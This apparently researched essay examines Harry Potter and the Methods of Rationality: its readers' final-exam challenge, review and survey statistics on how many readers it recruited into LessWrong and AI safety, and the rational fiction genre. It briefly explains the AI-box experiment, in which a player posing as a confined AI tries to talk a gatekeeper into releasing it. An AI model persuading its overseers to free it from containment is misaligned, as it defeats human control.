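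The long gaps between chapters gave readers time to develop theories. By April 2012 a LessWrong thread about chapter 84 had more than 1,097 comments, and a thread on TV Tropes had 3,057. Some fans recorded their guesses as formal forecasts so that they could check them later. *Methods of Rationality predictions* collects these forecasts, including a list of ways Harry might rescue Hermione at her trial. According to TV Tropes, a favourite theory on the story's Reddit forum during the final chapters was that Harry was still inside the magic mirror.

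Eneasz Brodski, a fan, began a weekly audio version of the story in 2011 and finished it on 29 August 2016 with 110 voice actors. By 2018 volunteers had translated at least parts of the story into fifteen languages, including Russian, and 7,278 people paid to have the Russian version printed. Fans organised more than 20 "wrap parties" on four continents for the last chapter.

### The final exam

Chapter 113 ends with Harry naked in a graveyard, holding only his wand, while Voldemort and 36 armed followers wait to kill him. Yudkowsky posted it on 28 February 2015, five years to the day after the first chapter, and told readers they had 60 hours to get Harry out. If someone posted a workable escape before 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 3 March, the story would continue to chapter 121; otherwise, readers would get "a shorter and sadder ending".

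Nobody could come to Harry's rescue, and he could use only powers he had already shown. He could not talk Voldemort into being good. Voldemort's followers would fire if Harry raised his wand or spoke in anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie. Harry could use time travel only if he first reached his time machine without its help. Each reader could submit one answer, as a review on FanFiction.Net, and Yudkowsky advised readers not to look at other people's answers first.

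Yudkowsky added that it was no use asking what a perfectly rational person would do, since anyone who knew that would have to be at least as clever. Readers had to say what they themselves would do, step by step. Answering that Harry should persuade Voldemort "to let him out of the box" would not count. The phrase alludes to Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk the other into releasing it.

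Yudkowsky had tested the idea of the exam three years earlier with Hermione's trial. HPMOR records that readers guessed almost every part of Harry's solution to the trial, and that several wrote that their studies had suffered. Yudkowsky noticed that many readers had passed over simple answers because they suspected a trick. He told them that their job was to outwit the universe, not the author.

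In 2015 the exam drew 2,026 reviews within a week, while most of the surrounding chapters drew fewer than 150. Yudkowsky posted on Reddit under the title "Help! My evil plan has worked all too well!", according to a note in the e-book text on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data. Volunteers divided the reading and sorted 1,843 answers in a shared spreadsheet.

The next chapter appeared at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 3 March, and the story continued to the longer ending. Harry keeps Voldemort talking, first by offering secrets and then by truthfully threatening to set off a huge explosion. While they talk, he transforms a speck of his wand into a thread of spider silk too fine to notice and runs it through the air around each follower's neck. He then turns the silk into carbon nanotubes, stronger and sharper than steel wire, and shrinks it. The followers die, Voldemort loses both hands, and Harry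 stuns him.

Some readers had found this solution. Of the first 88 entries in the spreadsheet, six propose a thread through the air and 22 contain no solution. The exam tested readers more as a group than individually, since one good answer among two thousand was enough to pass. Still, a couple of thousand people spent part of a weekend on a hard problem with explicit constraints, which few novels lead their readers to do.

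### What the press made of it

Daniel Snyder reported in The Atlantic in 2011 that HPMOR had caused uproar among fan fiction readers, drawing both praise and condemnation. He quoted the science fiction novelist David Brin, who called it "subtle and dramatic and stimulating". When it ended in 2015, the legal scholar William Baude wrote in The Washington Post that it was among his favourite books of the millennium. A Vice article described it as challenging and strangely mind-altering, but compared it to *Dianetics*, the L. Ron Hubbard self-help book that became the basis for Scientology. In 2023 Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch called it entertaining but "really tedious", and described its hero as a know-it-all.

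Fans of Rowling's books could be harsher than journalists. Members of the Dark Lord Potter forum complained that Yudkowsky lectured his readers and that he had not read past the third of Rowling's seven books. In mid-2010 their thread about the story was the third Google result for its title, so many newcomers probably saw these criticisms early on.

### Traces that readers left

A grant-maker wrote in 2019 that hundreds of thousands of people had read HPMOR, and the blogger Scott Alexander later repeated the figure. The documented counts are of pageviews, comments and members of online groups rather than readers, so the figure can only be an inference from numbers like these.

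| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | 9,403,977 pageviews on FanFiction.Net, repeat visits included | HPMOR |
| April 2012 | 435,362 pageviews on the story's own site | HPMOR |
| April 2012 | 17,417 reviews on FanFiction.Net; 2,934 Facebook "likes" | HPMOR |
| March 2015 | 26,000 reviews; 7,000 members of the Reddit forum | Vice |
| Early 2017 | 754 written reviews on Goodreads, a site for rating books | Fanlore |

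*HP: Methods of Rationality review statistics*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is the most thorough study of the reviews. Gwern began it in November 2012, during the long break after chapter 85, to find out how many readers the story was losing because of delays. He wrote a script to download every review, more than 18,000 of them, with its date, chapter and user name. If the readership was growing, each new chapter should have drawn more reviews than the last, and a slower rise after long gaps would show how many readers had been lost to the delays.

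No such rise appeared. A straight line fitted to the reviews each chapter received in its first week was almost flat, at about 128 minus a tenth of a review per chapter. The totals for each chapter fell and then rose, so he fitted a quadratic curve, where *n* is the chapter number:

reviews = 0.16479*n*² − 16.88265*n* + 543.84

The curve reaches its low of about 111 reviews near chapter 51, then rises more and more steeply. It predicted 311 reviews for chapter 86 and 503 for chapter 100 (95% range 215 to 792). When Gwern downloaded the reviews again in June 2017, there were 33,332 in total, with 175 for chapter 86 and 79 for chapter 100.

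A reader on Reddit had already suggested that the analysis might be skewed because people who discover a serial often read straight through and leave one review on the newest chapter. Chapter 85 was the newest for months, which would have bent the end of the curve upwards. Yudkowsky also released chapters 99 to 101 together, and readers mostly saved their comments for the last one.

Gwern returned to the question in May 2013 with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long groups of patients live. By then people had left 20,447 reviews under 7,508 user names, and only 35% of those names had more than one review. He counted a reviewer as lost if their last review was of chapter 82 or earlier. People who started reviewing after late November 2010, when new chapters began to come out more slowly, dropped out at a rate about a third higher than those who started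 earlier. That would fit with delays driving readers away, but Gwern allowed that the later chapters might have changed in subject or attracted less devoted people.

Reviewers are a poor sample of readers. In the Reddit discussion, one critic said that people like him never left reviews, and Gwern answered that so large a sample "makes up for a multitude of sins". The critic's objection holds, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias in who takes part, as Gwern partly conceded. People who read a PDF or listened to the podcast had no reason to visit FanFiction.Net. After June 2011 readers could use the story's own site instead, and from that November they could discuss the story on Reddit, so the readership could have grown while review counts stayed flat.

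### A low and a high estimate

Pageviews are a better starting point, because silent readers produce them too. The two counts from April 2012, when the story had 85 chapters, add up to 9.84 million. Anyone who had kept up with it online had loaded at least 85 pages, and more if they reread chapters or kept checking for new ones. The rest of the traffic came from people who tried the story and stopped.

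The low case assumes that readers who kept up produced 60% of the pageviews and loaded each chapter twice. It also assumes that their number grew after April 2012 only as fast as the reviews, which rose 1.9 times by June 2017. The high case assumes that they produced 80% of the pageviews and loaded each chapter once, and it doubles the growth to allow for readers who had moved to the new site, e-books, audio and translations. All these figures are guesses except the growth in reviews.

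| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Pageviews from people who kept up | 5.9 million | 7.9 million |
| Pageviews per person | 170 | 85 |
| Readers up to date in April 2012 | 35,000 | 93,000 |
| Growth to June 2017 | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
| People who had read the whole story by June 2017 | 66,000 | 350,000 |

The remaining pageviews allow a guess at how many people gave up on the story. Yudkowsky's preface told readers to stop if they still disliked it after chapter 10. If those who gave up loaded ten pages each, between 200,000 and 400,000 people had tried the story and left by April 2012. Automated visits and repeat attempts would lower that number.

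"Hundreds of thousands" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people started HPMOR. Hundreds of thousands may also have finished it, but the number of finishers could well be below 100,000. The Reddit forum's 7,000 members in March 2015 would be about a tenth of all finishers on the low estimate and a fiftieth on the high one. Most readers seem to have enjoyed the book and gone no further, so surveys that ask LessWrong users how they found the site do not include them.

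### Appeals for money and recruits

Yudkowsky used the author's notes to ask readers for donations as well as reviews. In August 2011 MIRI had a donor match of up to $125,000 and had raised only $39,000 with days to go. At the top of chapter 73 he announced that he would release finished chapters every six days. The interval would drop to five days if donations reached $50,000, four days at $75,000, and three days at the full $125,000.

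Some readers were furious. One called it unacceptable to ask for tens of thousands of dollars for a cause most of them probably didn't care about, and others pointed out that Yudkowsky was raising money for his own employer. His defenders answered that the chapters would appear anyway and that donations would only bring them forward by a few days. When someone on LessWrong offered the institute $10,000, Yudkowsky asked for the donor's name so he could count the cheque towards the next threshold, and offered the donor credit with "my thousands of fanatic readers".

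The drive probably reached its target, since Yudkowsky recalled the following spring that the previous run of chapters had ended at a pace of one every three days. The share of the money that came from readers is unknown.

Later appeals did not offer this bargain. In December 2013 he told readers that the investor Peter Thiel would match up to $250,000 in gifts to MIRI, and would triple-match large gifts from new donors. He calculated that a new donor who gave $2,500 through an employer that matched it would bring MIRI $20,000. In the same note he asked for donations to CFAR, which had raised $47,840 of the $150,000 it hoped for by the start of January 2014, according to HPMOR. A year later he reported that CFAR had raised $49,342 towards a target of $120,000. CFAR said in 2015 that much of the previous year's money had come from a few large gifts, so thousands of small donations from fans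 are unlikely to have been decisive.

The notes also advertised ways to take part, which may have mattered more for AI safety than the money. In several notes from the spring of 2012, collected on HPMOR, Yudkowsky invited readers to CFAR's workshops, offered prizes of $50 and $500 for new exercises, and asked for teachers, assistants and people to test the exercises on. In the note to chapter 85, he shared a letter from a parent whose 12-year-old used to hate maths and now wanted to understand Bayes' rule, then announced a free week at Berkeley for 20 mathematically gifted teenagers. In another note he referred readers to the Sequences, calling the story "but a shadow" of them.

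Yudkowsky made his most direct appeal in the note of December 2013. Borrowing a term from role-playing games, he told readers that to be player characters they had to involve themselves in the plot. He thought the plot of the present, seen from a hundred million years in the future, was likely to be the creation of AI or the next great advance in human rationality. He wrote that important things were accomplished by "whoever actually shows up", not by the people who were best suited or responsible.

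## Survey evidence on who came in through the story

Volunteers on LessWrong surveyed the site's users ten times between 2009 and 2023, in a tradition started by Scott Alexander. The first survey drew 166 responses. Later ones drew 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013, 1,503 in 2014 and 3,083 in 2016, before responses fell to about 300 in 2017. *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) had only 61 respondents, too few to estimate the share of users who arrived by a given route to within ten percentage points. Responses rose to 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023.

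The survey organisers asked people how they had found LessWrong, and HPMOR was one of the possible answers. It has usually been the most common answer. The other common answers changed between *2012 Survey Results* (2012) and the 2023 results.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Overcoming Bias | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| A link on another blog | 23.5% | 9.6% |
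| Slate Star Codex, later Astral Codex Ten | did not yet exist | 16.3% |
| A friend | 12.4% | 11.1% |

HPMOR was the third most common answer in 2012, behind links from blogs and Overcoming Bias, neither of which was another single work that had attracted newcomers. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, so most of the 265 people who gave that answer had moved over with its writers. The blog links came from many sites. The largest identifiable sources, Common Sense Atheism and the technology forum Hacker News, sent 20 people each, while HPMOR sent 262. Another seven people came from TV Tropes, where fans were discussing the story at length, so the blog figure may include a few people whom HPMOR brought in indirectly.

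By 2023, HPMOR was well ahead, with 149 people. Its lead is partly due to Slate Star Codex, Alexander's own blog, being listed separately from other blogs. Together, the blogs would have a 25.9% share, close behind the story. Search engines accounted for 7.5% and effective altruism sites for 4%. In years when the organisers offered "other fiction" as an answer, only about 1% of people chose it.

The 2023 sample may lean towards HPMOR fans. Responses jumped more in a day when two podcasts mentioned the survey than when LessWrong put a banner on its front page. One of the podcasts, The Bayesian Conspiracy, shares its name with Harry's secret society and is co-hosted by Eneasz Brodski, who made the HPMOR audiobook. Only 16 respondents said they found the survey through that podcast. Even if all 16 were HPMOR arrivals, leaving them out would lower the story's share only to about 26%. But some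 listeners probably went to LessWrong to look for the survey and then named the site as their source, so the distortion could be larger.

HPMOR was still bringing people in three or more years after its last chapter. Among 2023 survey respondents who had been in the community for five years or less, 65 (21.5%) named HPMOR, 18.5% named Slate Star Codex, and 12.9% named friends.

Among everyone else, HPMOR's share works out at about 38%. The story may have recruited more strongly while it was being published and just afterwards. Or the people it brought in may have stayed longer than those who came by other routes, and so made up more of the long-time members who were still there to answer. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it misses everyone who has left.

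### What the arrivals were like

Gender is the only characteristic that *2012 Survey Results* reports separately for respondents who came to LessWrong through HPMOR. Women made up 14% of this group, compared with about 10% of all respondents. That is about 37 women, rather than the 26 expected at the overall rate. The report treats the difference as minor.

The figures for age, education and money cover all respondents together. The median age was 26, and about 41% were students. With so many students, it is unsurprising that some 28% had only finished high school, while about 37% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Respondents who came through HPMOR were little more than a fifth of the sample, so they could have been several years younger than the rest without changing these figures much.

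Respondents gave an average of $309 a year to the Singularity Institute and CFAR. But at least three quarters of those who answered the question gave nothing, so a few large donors must account for the average. It is unknown whether any of these donors came through the story.

Finding LessWrong did not necessarily make people worry about AI. In 2012 the survey's organisers asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5% and unfriendly AI with 13.5%. That year, 39 respondents, or 3.3%, gave AI as their profession. By 2023, 15.6% of respondents worked or studied in AI, though that includes people building ordinary AI products as well as people working on AI safety.

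Some users had not reached the essays that Yudkowsky's notes directed his readers to. In 2012, 8.4% of respondents (99 people) had never heard of the Sequences, while about a quarter had read nearly all of them. The write-up told the 8.4% that the Sequences were by the man who wrote HPMOR, as if they were more likely to know the story. The results don't break the answer down by entry route, so they don't show how many of the 99 came through HPMOR, and some may have come from elsewhere, such as Hacker News. By 2023 the figure had fallen to 2.9%, perhaps partly because the smaller survey reached more devoted users.

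The 2012 survey also tested whether respondents knew how sure to be, a skill that matters a great deal to rationalists. Respondents guessed the year the mathematician Thomas Bayes was born and gave the probability that their guess was within 20 years. Those who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time. About 210 active members who had been in the community for at least two years did no better. Respondents had done well on the previous year's question, so this one may just have been misleading. Still, Yudkowsky's plan was to produce better reasoners first and let them come round to his view of AI, and the people he had attracted were badly overconfident on this test.

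### Closer to AI safety

Effective altruism's own survey asks people how they first heard of the movement, but HPMOR is not one of the fixed answers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the two most common answers were personal contacts (16.3%) and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice (12.8%). Respondents could add details in their own words, and those who mentioned HPMOR mostly appeared under the answer "LessWrong".

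A survey's fixed answers can hide an important influence. Jon Behar made this criticism of an earlier EA survey, whose summary listed personal contacts at 14% and LessWrong and 80,000 Hours at 9.6% each. The list left out the philosopher Peter Singer, although Behar pointed out that 203 respondents (9.5%) had named him in their comments. Behar disclosed that he worked for The Life You Can Save, a charity that Singer founded.

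The LessWrong figure allows a rough estimate of how many effective altruists came through HPMOR. If the story accounted for 22% to 28.5% of those who came through LessWrong, as it did for LessWrong's own users, it brought in 2% to 3% of the movement, or about 45 to 60 of the 2,137 people in Behar's count. The estimate leaves out anyone who read HPMOR, never used LessWrong and heard about effective altruism from a friend. It may still be too high, because organisers advertised early EA surveys on LessWrong and so probably overrepresented its users.

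By 2019, LessWrong had clearly become less important as a way into effective altruism, while 80,000 Hours was bringing in 17% of newcomers. *EA Survey 2022* found that 80,000 Hours was especially important to people who had become involved since 2016. Podcasts also grew quickly, and Rethink Priorities found that they had introduced 15.2% of the people who joined in 2020. HPMOR could therefore have remained just as important a route into LessWrong while becoming a less important route into the wider movement.

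Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of AI safety, surveyed a more relevant group in autumn 2020. Most of the 217 respondents worked on the long-term future or were interested in doing so, and reducing the risk from AI is a large part of that work. The foundation invited people whose careers it expected to do unusual amounts of good, and asked them for their life stories as well as tick-box answers. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation wanted to learn which efforts to recruit such people had worked.

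The foundation's staff tagged each of these life stories by how the person had first encountered the ideas, and HPMOR had its own tag. A somewhat larger share of people had come through LessWrong and HPMOR than in the EA Survey, although personal contact was again the most common route, at roughly a quarter.

If a friend mentioned HPMOR in passing and the person loved it, finished it and spent months on LessWrong, the staff credited HPMOR in their tags. They reasoned that anyone could have recommended it, but no other book would have had the same effect. They credited the friend only if the friend had contributed a good deal more. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the book was hard to replace, which is part of what one would want to find out. Another person played some part in 36% of first contacts, a higher share than the tags show.

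Rose places Yudkowsky's works among the influences that had helped respondents most, alongside 80,000 Hours, Singer's writing and that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. CFAR and LessWrong ranked slightly lower. This is strong evidence that Yudkowsky mattered to people in the field, but it doesn't separate the effect of HPMOR from that of the Sequences. The staff gave each influence points according to how much respondents said it had helped or hindered them, and none of the 34 on their list received more than 10% of the total.

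People's answers also depended on how the question was asked. The staff looked closely at 50 respondents, who had first named the most important influences on their lives unprompted and later chosen from the list. About a fifth chose something from the list over an influence they had named earlier. People may therefore be more likely to say they arrived through HPMOR when a questionnaire offers it as an answer, as LessWrong's does, than when they have to think of it themselves.

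Respondents reported bad experiences more often with rationalist organisations and writings than with others. Rose warns that the survey mostly recorded success stories, since anyone these influences had driven away altogether would not have been invited. The results therefore can't show whether HPMOR attracted more people than it put off.

No one appears to have surveyed alignment researchers or trainees on whether fiction brought them into the field. The Open Philanthropy sample is the closest substitute, but it is now six years old. Most of the influences in it took effect between 2015 and 2018, before chatbots made AI risk a regular news topic.

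### From readers to users

Based on pageviews, an estimated 35,000 to 93,000 people were up to date with HPMOR by April 2012. Including people who had tried it and given up, the estimate is 290,000 to 430,000. Dividing the 262 people in the 2012 survey who arrived through HPMOR by either estimate gives a conversion rate.

| Group of readers | Estimated size | HPMOR arrivals per 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
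| Up to date with the story | 35,000 to 93,000 | 3 to 7 |
| Everyone who had tried it | 290,000 to 430,000 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

These rates are minimums, because the survey missed many of the people the story had brought to the site. *2012 Survey Results* cites a count of 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments on LessWrong, but only about 620 respondents had ever written any. Some of the 1,390 had left the site by then, but they belong in a count of everyone who had ever arrived. If the survey missed HPMOR arrivals in the same proportion, there were about 590 of them, and the rate among readers who kept up was between 6 and 17 per thousand.

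The survey would have missed other recruits however good it was. One of the organiser's friends didn't take it because she spent more time on the chat channel than on the main site, and another mostly went to meetups. A reader might also have gone directly to a CFAR workshop or an effective altruism group, or read HPMOR in 2012 and not looked at LessWrong until 2019.

Even so, well over nine in ten readers who followed the story seem never to have joined the site, and liking the book was clearly not enough to make people join. *What do Russian Olympiad winners think of HPMOR* reports that more than half of the winners who rated the book gave it ten out of ten, but these ratings don't show what the winners did next. The organiser of the 2023 LessWrong survey recalls a date with a woman who read a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction, including HPMOR, and had no interest in LessWrong.

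If the people who came in through the story were as likely to work on AI as the whole 2012 sample (3.3%), about nine of them did. The same calculation for 2023 gives 23. The real figure for AI safety could be much higher, since the story may have appealed particularly to people inclined towards that work, and many researchers never take LessWrong surveys. The surveys alone support a claim of dozens of people, and a claim of thousands would need other evidence.

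### Alexander's claim

In September 2025, Alexander reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Astral Codex Ten. Near the end of *Book Review* (2025), he credits HPMOR with winning over "a substantial percent of the world's smartest STEM undergrads". He says he still meets bright young Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) students who work on AI safety. When he asks them in public why they do, he says, they mention an academic advisor, but later in private they admit it was the fan fiction.

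Alexander is a better witness than most because he started the LessWrong surveys and had seen for himself what share of respondents came through HPMOR. He also admits that he was among those who had suggested to Yudkowsky, then almost the only person working full-time on the problem, that writing a Harry Potter story was perhaps not the best use of his time. He now thinks they were completely wrong.

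If he is right about the students' embarrassment, surveys could be missing some of HPMOR's influence. This is less likely on LessWrong, where few people would be ashamed of having read it. It could matter more in the Open Philanthropy survey, because the foundation knew who had given each answer. Respondents who thought they might later want its funding may have preferred to credit an advisor rather than Harry Potter fan fiction.

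But Alexander doesn't say how many such students he has met, and they are not a random selection. A student who knows his blog well enough to confide in him is much more likely than the average AI safety researcher to have come through LessWrong and its fiction. In an earlier post about grant proposals, he wrote more cautiously that "a surprising number of people" reached rationality and effective altruism through HPMOR. The surveys easily support that claim, but not the one about the world's best science students, because they didn't cover most of those students.

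Alexander also reckons that HPMOR probably brought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor", valuing the recruits' time at the pay that AI companies offer top researchers. He gives no calculation, but $3 billion would pay 300 researchers for a decade at $1 million a year each, or 30 researchers at $10 million a year each.

Thirty is within the range that the surveys suggest, and 300 is possible given how many people they miss. The price is harder to defend. A company pays a researcher what the work is worth to the company, but the work's value for AI safety may be far higher or almost nothing. Some of the recruits earned those salaries at companies that Yudkowsky would like to stop, so it is hard to count their labour as a gift to him. The calculation also assumes that no recruit would have done anything for AI safety without the story.

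People can also misremember the details of how they arrived. The organiser of the 2023 survey remembered, after ten years, finding LessWrong through Yudkowsky's notes, which regularly reminded readers to visit the site. When the organiser checked FanFiction.Net, only one or two of the notes appeared to do so. One reminder may well have been enough, especially as Yudkowsky's pen name was the name of the site.

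### Whether they would have come anyway

Many people who read HPMOR reached LessWrong by another route. In 2012, 849 survey respondents had read at least part of the story, and 659 of them had read everything published by then. Only 262 people said they found LessWrong through it, so at least 69% of these readers credited something else. Some of the 262 would surely have found the site another way, but how many is unknown.

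The site's growth puts a rough limit on the story's direct effect. The survey had 166 responses in 2009, before HPMOR began, and 1,195 in 2012. Even if none of the respondents who named HPMOR as their way in would have come otherwise, removing them leaves 933, more than five times the 2009 figure. They therefore account for at most about a quarter of the increase, part of which may reflect better publicity for the survey.

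The story's full effect could be larger, because counting only the people who named HPMOR leaves out those who came through its readers. In 2012, 147 people had come through a friend, and some of those friends must have been HPMOR readers. If those friends had come through HPMOR at the same rate as everyone else, the story helped bring in about 32 more people. Bloggers who had found LessWrong through the story also linked to the site, and their readers were counted as arrivals from blogs.

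The story may have done as much by reaching people early as by reaching people who would otherwise never have been reached. Rose reports that respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20, on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age. A Harry Potter story can reach a 16-year-old more easily than a philosophy seminar or a careers charity can. Someone who read it at 16 and would otherwise have found LessWrong at 20 gained four years, perhaps including the time when they chose a degree. In the surveys, that person can't be distinguished from someone who would otherwise never have heard of AI safety.

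## Rational fiction as a genre and a fandom

Within months of HPMOR's first chapters, other writers were reworking familiar stories in the same way. Their readers came to call these stories rational fiction and gathered on a Reddit forum, r/rational, to share them. These later stories offer a rough check on the claims made for HPMOR, because if its genre drew people to AI safety, other rational fiction should have drawn some too.

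### The rules

Fanlore's *Rational Fic* gives the Reddit forum's definition of rational fiction, in which characters solve problems by using their knowledge and resources creatively, and the story makes the reasons for their decisions clear. The world follows consistent rules, and the climax depends on a satisfying, intelligent solution. Rationalist fiction is a narrower category that also focuses on how characters think or try to think better. Rational fiction can therefore be just entertainment, although Fanlore reports that many fans want all of it to teach.

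The forum's members voted on their definition, according to a fan in *Rationalist fiction discussion*, a thread on the Sufficient Velocity forum. The fan doubted that it had settled much, saying that people had enjoyed a "fuzzy set" of things in HPMOR and wanted more of them, but disagreed about which mattered most.

Fan fiction writers usually follow the genre's rules by fixing problems in the original story. They look for an idiot plot, one that would collapse if a character behaved sensibly, and make that character more sensible. They then have to make the villains more capable as well, or the hero would win too early. Fanlore notes that the characters can end up unrecognisable.

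Yudkowsky's 2009 post asking for rationalist fiction had set a stricter standard. The hero's skill had to come from training that other people in the story's world also received. The author had to tell readers some of the principles and show the hero using them at the time, rather than explain them afterwards. Yudkowsky could name only two writers who managed all this: Marc Stiegler, for *David's Sling*, and A. E. van Vogt, whose Null-A novels of the 1940s gave Yudkowsky the phrase "the map is not the territory". Van Vogt is a doubtful choice, since his supposedly ordinary hero turns out to have an extra brain.

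One commenter defended Sherlock Holmes, whom Yudkowsky had called a "mutant superhero". In a typical story, Holmes first astonishes a client with a deduction and then explains it, which gives the reader a pattern for solving the main mystery from clues in the text. Another commenter recommended R. Scott Bakker's *Prince of Nothing* trilogy because its hero had given him a strong sense of "I could do that", which lasted "right up until I actually try". The hero is the product of centuries of selective breeding and catches arrows in mid-air. Evidently, readers can follow a character's thoughts and feel they are learning a skill without actually learning it.

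### Writing someone cleverer than oneself

In *Hero Licensing*, an imaginary conversation mostly written three years before its publication, Yudkowsky (2017) complains that authors show a character's intelligence through surface features. The genius speaks dozens of languages, feels alienated or, in films, has a British accent, and then wins as if he had "a magic sword" in his brain. Such stories don't show the character making good predictions and choices.

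Yudkowsky's explanation, which he takes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that you would have to be as clever as a cleverer person to know exactly what they would do. He had made the same point to readers in HPMOR's final exam. Authors do have some advantages over their characters. They can spend a week on a decision that takes the hero a second, and they choose which facts will turn out to matter. Choosing the facts makes cheating easy, because an author can invent one to rescue any plan.

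Yudkowsky's advice on the problem is in his *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of Tumblr posts. Soon after he finished it, katydee (2014) shared it with LessWrong on 30 December 2014 in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*. According to the summary of the principle in the introduction to fiction on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem must be fair, so that the reader could have solved it first. A reader who has all the relevant facts can check the hero's reasoning and tell when the author has cheated.

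Yudkowsky later used the same idea about intelligence in his public case about AI. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that films have wrongly taught people to expect obvious mistakes from a brilliant machine. Its example is Ultron, the AI villain of an *Avengers* film, who tries to exterminate life by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. He guards the city with robots that the heroes can fight hand to hand. According to the page, a frightening villain would notice any flaw in his plan that the audience could. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the chatbot GPT-4o for better plans than Ultron's, and it produced a long list.

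Readers of rational fiction often encounter intelligent villains, so they may be slower to assume that people could easily outwit a superintelligent AI. But reading about these villains gives them no reason to accept other steps in the argument for AI risk, such as that someone will build a superintelligent AI or that it would be hostile.

### Four stories

Alicorn, a LessWrong writer, began *Luminosity* in 2010. It retells Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight*, in which a teenager, Bella Swan, falls in love with a vampire. Alicorn's Bella fills notebooks with her thoughts and keeps asking herself what she wants, what she has, and how she can best use the second to get the first. Soon after she discovers that vampires exist, she decides to become one, largely because they don't die of old age.

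"Luminosity" was Alicorn's word for accurate knowledge of one's own mind, and she had written a series of LessWrong essays about it earlier that year. Her novel is therefore rationalist fiction in the strict sense, with a method that readers can copy using pen and paper. But readers can't check Bella's conclusions about what she wants as they can check Harry's arithmetic about wizard genes, because Bella is right only in the sense that Alicorn decided what she wants. Bella also learns little from self-knowledge about what other people will do, and the Volturi, who rule the vampires, remain a serious danger to her.

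*The Metropolitan Man* (2014), by Alexander Wales, is set in 1934, when Superman appears in Metropolis. The main character is the villain, Lex Luthor. He sees that Superman's feats are impossible under known physics and asks what is really going on. He also asks what would happen if someone so powerful turned against humanity.

Some invented figures illustrate Luthor's worry. About two billion people were alive in 1934, so a 1% chance that Superman will one day kill them all amounts to 20 million expected deaths. If he rescues 100 people a day, he will need almost 550 years to save that many. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 2,000, and he needs only 20 days. The result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, and an attempt to kill Superman might turn him against people. Yudkowsky's argument about AI is similar because it also concerns a being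 that could destroy everyone and whose good intentions nobody can guarantee.

Wales tells some of the story from the reporter Lois Lane's point of view, so that Luthor's is not the only view of Superman. This fits the advice in Yudkowsky's *How to Write Deep Characters*, which quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card's rule that propaganda works only if readers feel the author has been completely fair to the other side. Yudkowsky adds that an excellent way to achieve this is to write about a moral dilemma the author is still trying to resolve.

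Domagoj Kurmaić, a Croatian writer, published *Mother of Learning* online between 2011 and 2020. Its protagonist, Zorian, is a student of magic who keeps reliving a month that ends with an attack on his city, carrying only his memories into each repeat. He can change one thing and see what follows, almost as in a controlled experiment, although he is not the only person who remembers earlier rounds. He spends many of the repeats mastering one branch of magic after another and finding out who is behind the attack.

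Kurmaić's novel meets the Reddit forum's definition of rational fiction without explaining any cognitive biases. Zorian's main advantage is unlimited time to practise, which no reader can acquire, though readers might admire his patience and willingness to learn from failure.

Scott Alexander's *Unsong* ran from the end of 2015 to May 2017. In the story, Apollo 8 crashes into a crystal sphere around the Earth in 1968, and physics begins to give way to Jewish mysticism. Speaking certain Names of God produces miracles. Corporations copyright the Names and pay workers to recite random syllables until they find new ones. The narrator accidentally finds a Name that gives objects a soul, and he and a friend plan to use it on a computer, which could then try syllables much faster than people can.

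LessWrong describes much of the fiction on its site as "munchkining", gamers' slang for exploiting a system's rules to gain enormous power, and apologises for the puns. *Unsong* has a lot of both. Its characters treat puns and coincidences as evidence about how the universe works, and in their world they are right. Rationalists usually warn people against seeing such patterns, so the book is partly a joke for readers who already know the warning. Readers who had never heard of LessWrong could enjoy the story but would be unlikely to learn that warning from it.

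### Worm and the edge of the genre

*Worm*, a web serial by John McCrae, who writes as Wildbow, came from outside the movement. It ran from 2011 to 2013 and is well over a million words long. Its heroine, Taylor, is a bullied teenager who can control insects, a power that seems weak in a city full of superheroes. She uses it inventively to beat stronger opponents, and they adapt. McCrae also works out where superpowers come from and why they behave as they do.

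BookWyrm's *rational fiction*, a page on a social site for readers, includes basically anything by Wildbow in the genre, along with the work of Yudkowsky, Alexander and the established science fiction novelists Greg Egan and Neal Stephenson. Wildbow himself does not seem to have been following a set method. According to a comment on katydee's post, when someone showed him Yudkowsky's guide he replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural."

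His reply, if the commenter reported it correctly, supports a complaint from some readers, recorded on Fanlore, that the definition means little because any good story needs a believable world and believable people. Fans have argued over whether the manga *Death Note* and the *Artemis Fowl* books belong in the genre, and some include Andy Weir's *The Martian*. A broader definition makes the genre less connected to LessWrong.

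### Where the fans gathered

Most of the genre's activity has taken place on sites that its fans don't run. The subreddit r/rational has been the main meeting place, where readers recommend stories, help one another build imaginary worlds and enter themed writing challenges. Fans also chat on Discord. Long serials found a much larger general audience on Royal Road, a web fiction site where *Mother of Learning* became one of the best-known titles.

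Attempts to build separate homes for the genre were less successful. According to Fanlore, Ray Alez announced an archive called rationalfiction.io in 2015, and it had closed by 2020. *Rational Fiction*, a community on the Reddit alternative Lemmy, had 61 readers in February 2025, about a year after it opened. Its description specifies characters who act for good reasons as they understand their situation, and doesn't mention teaching anybody to reason.

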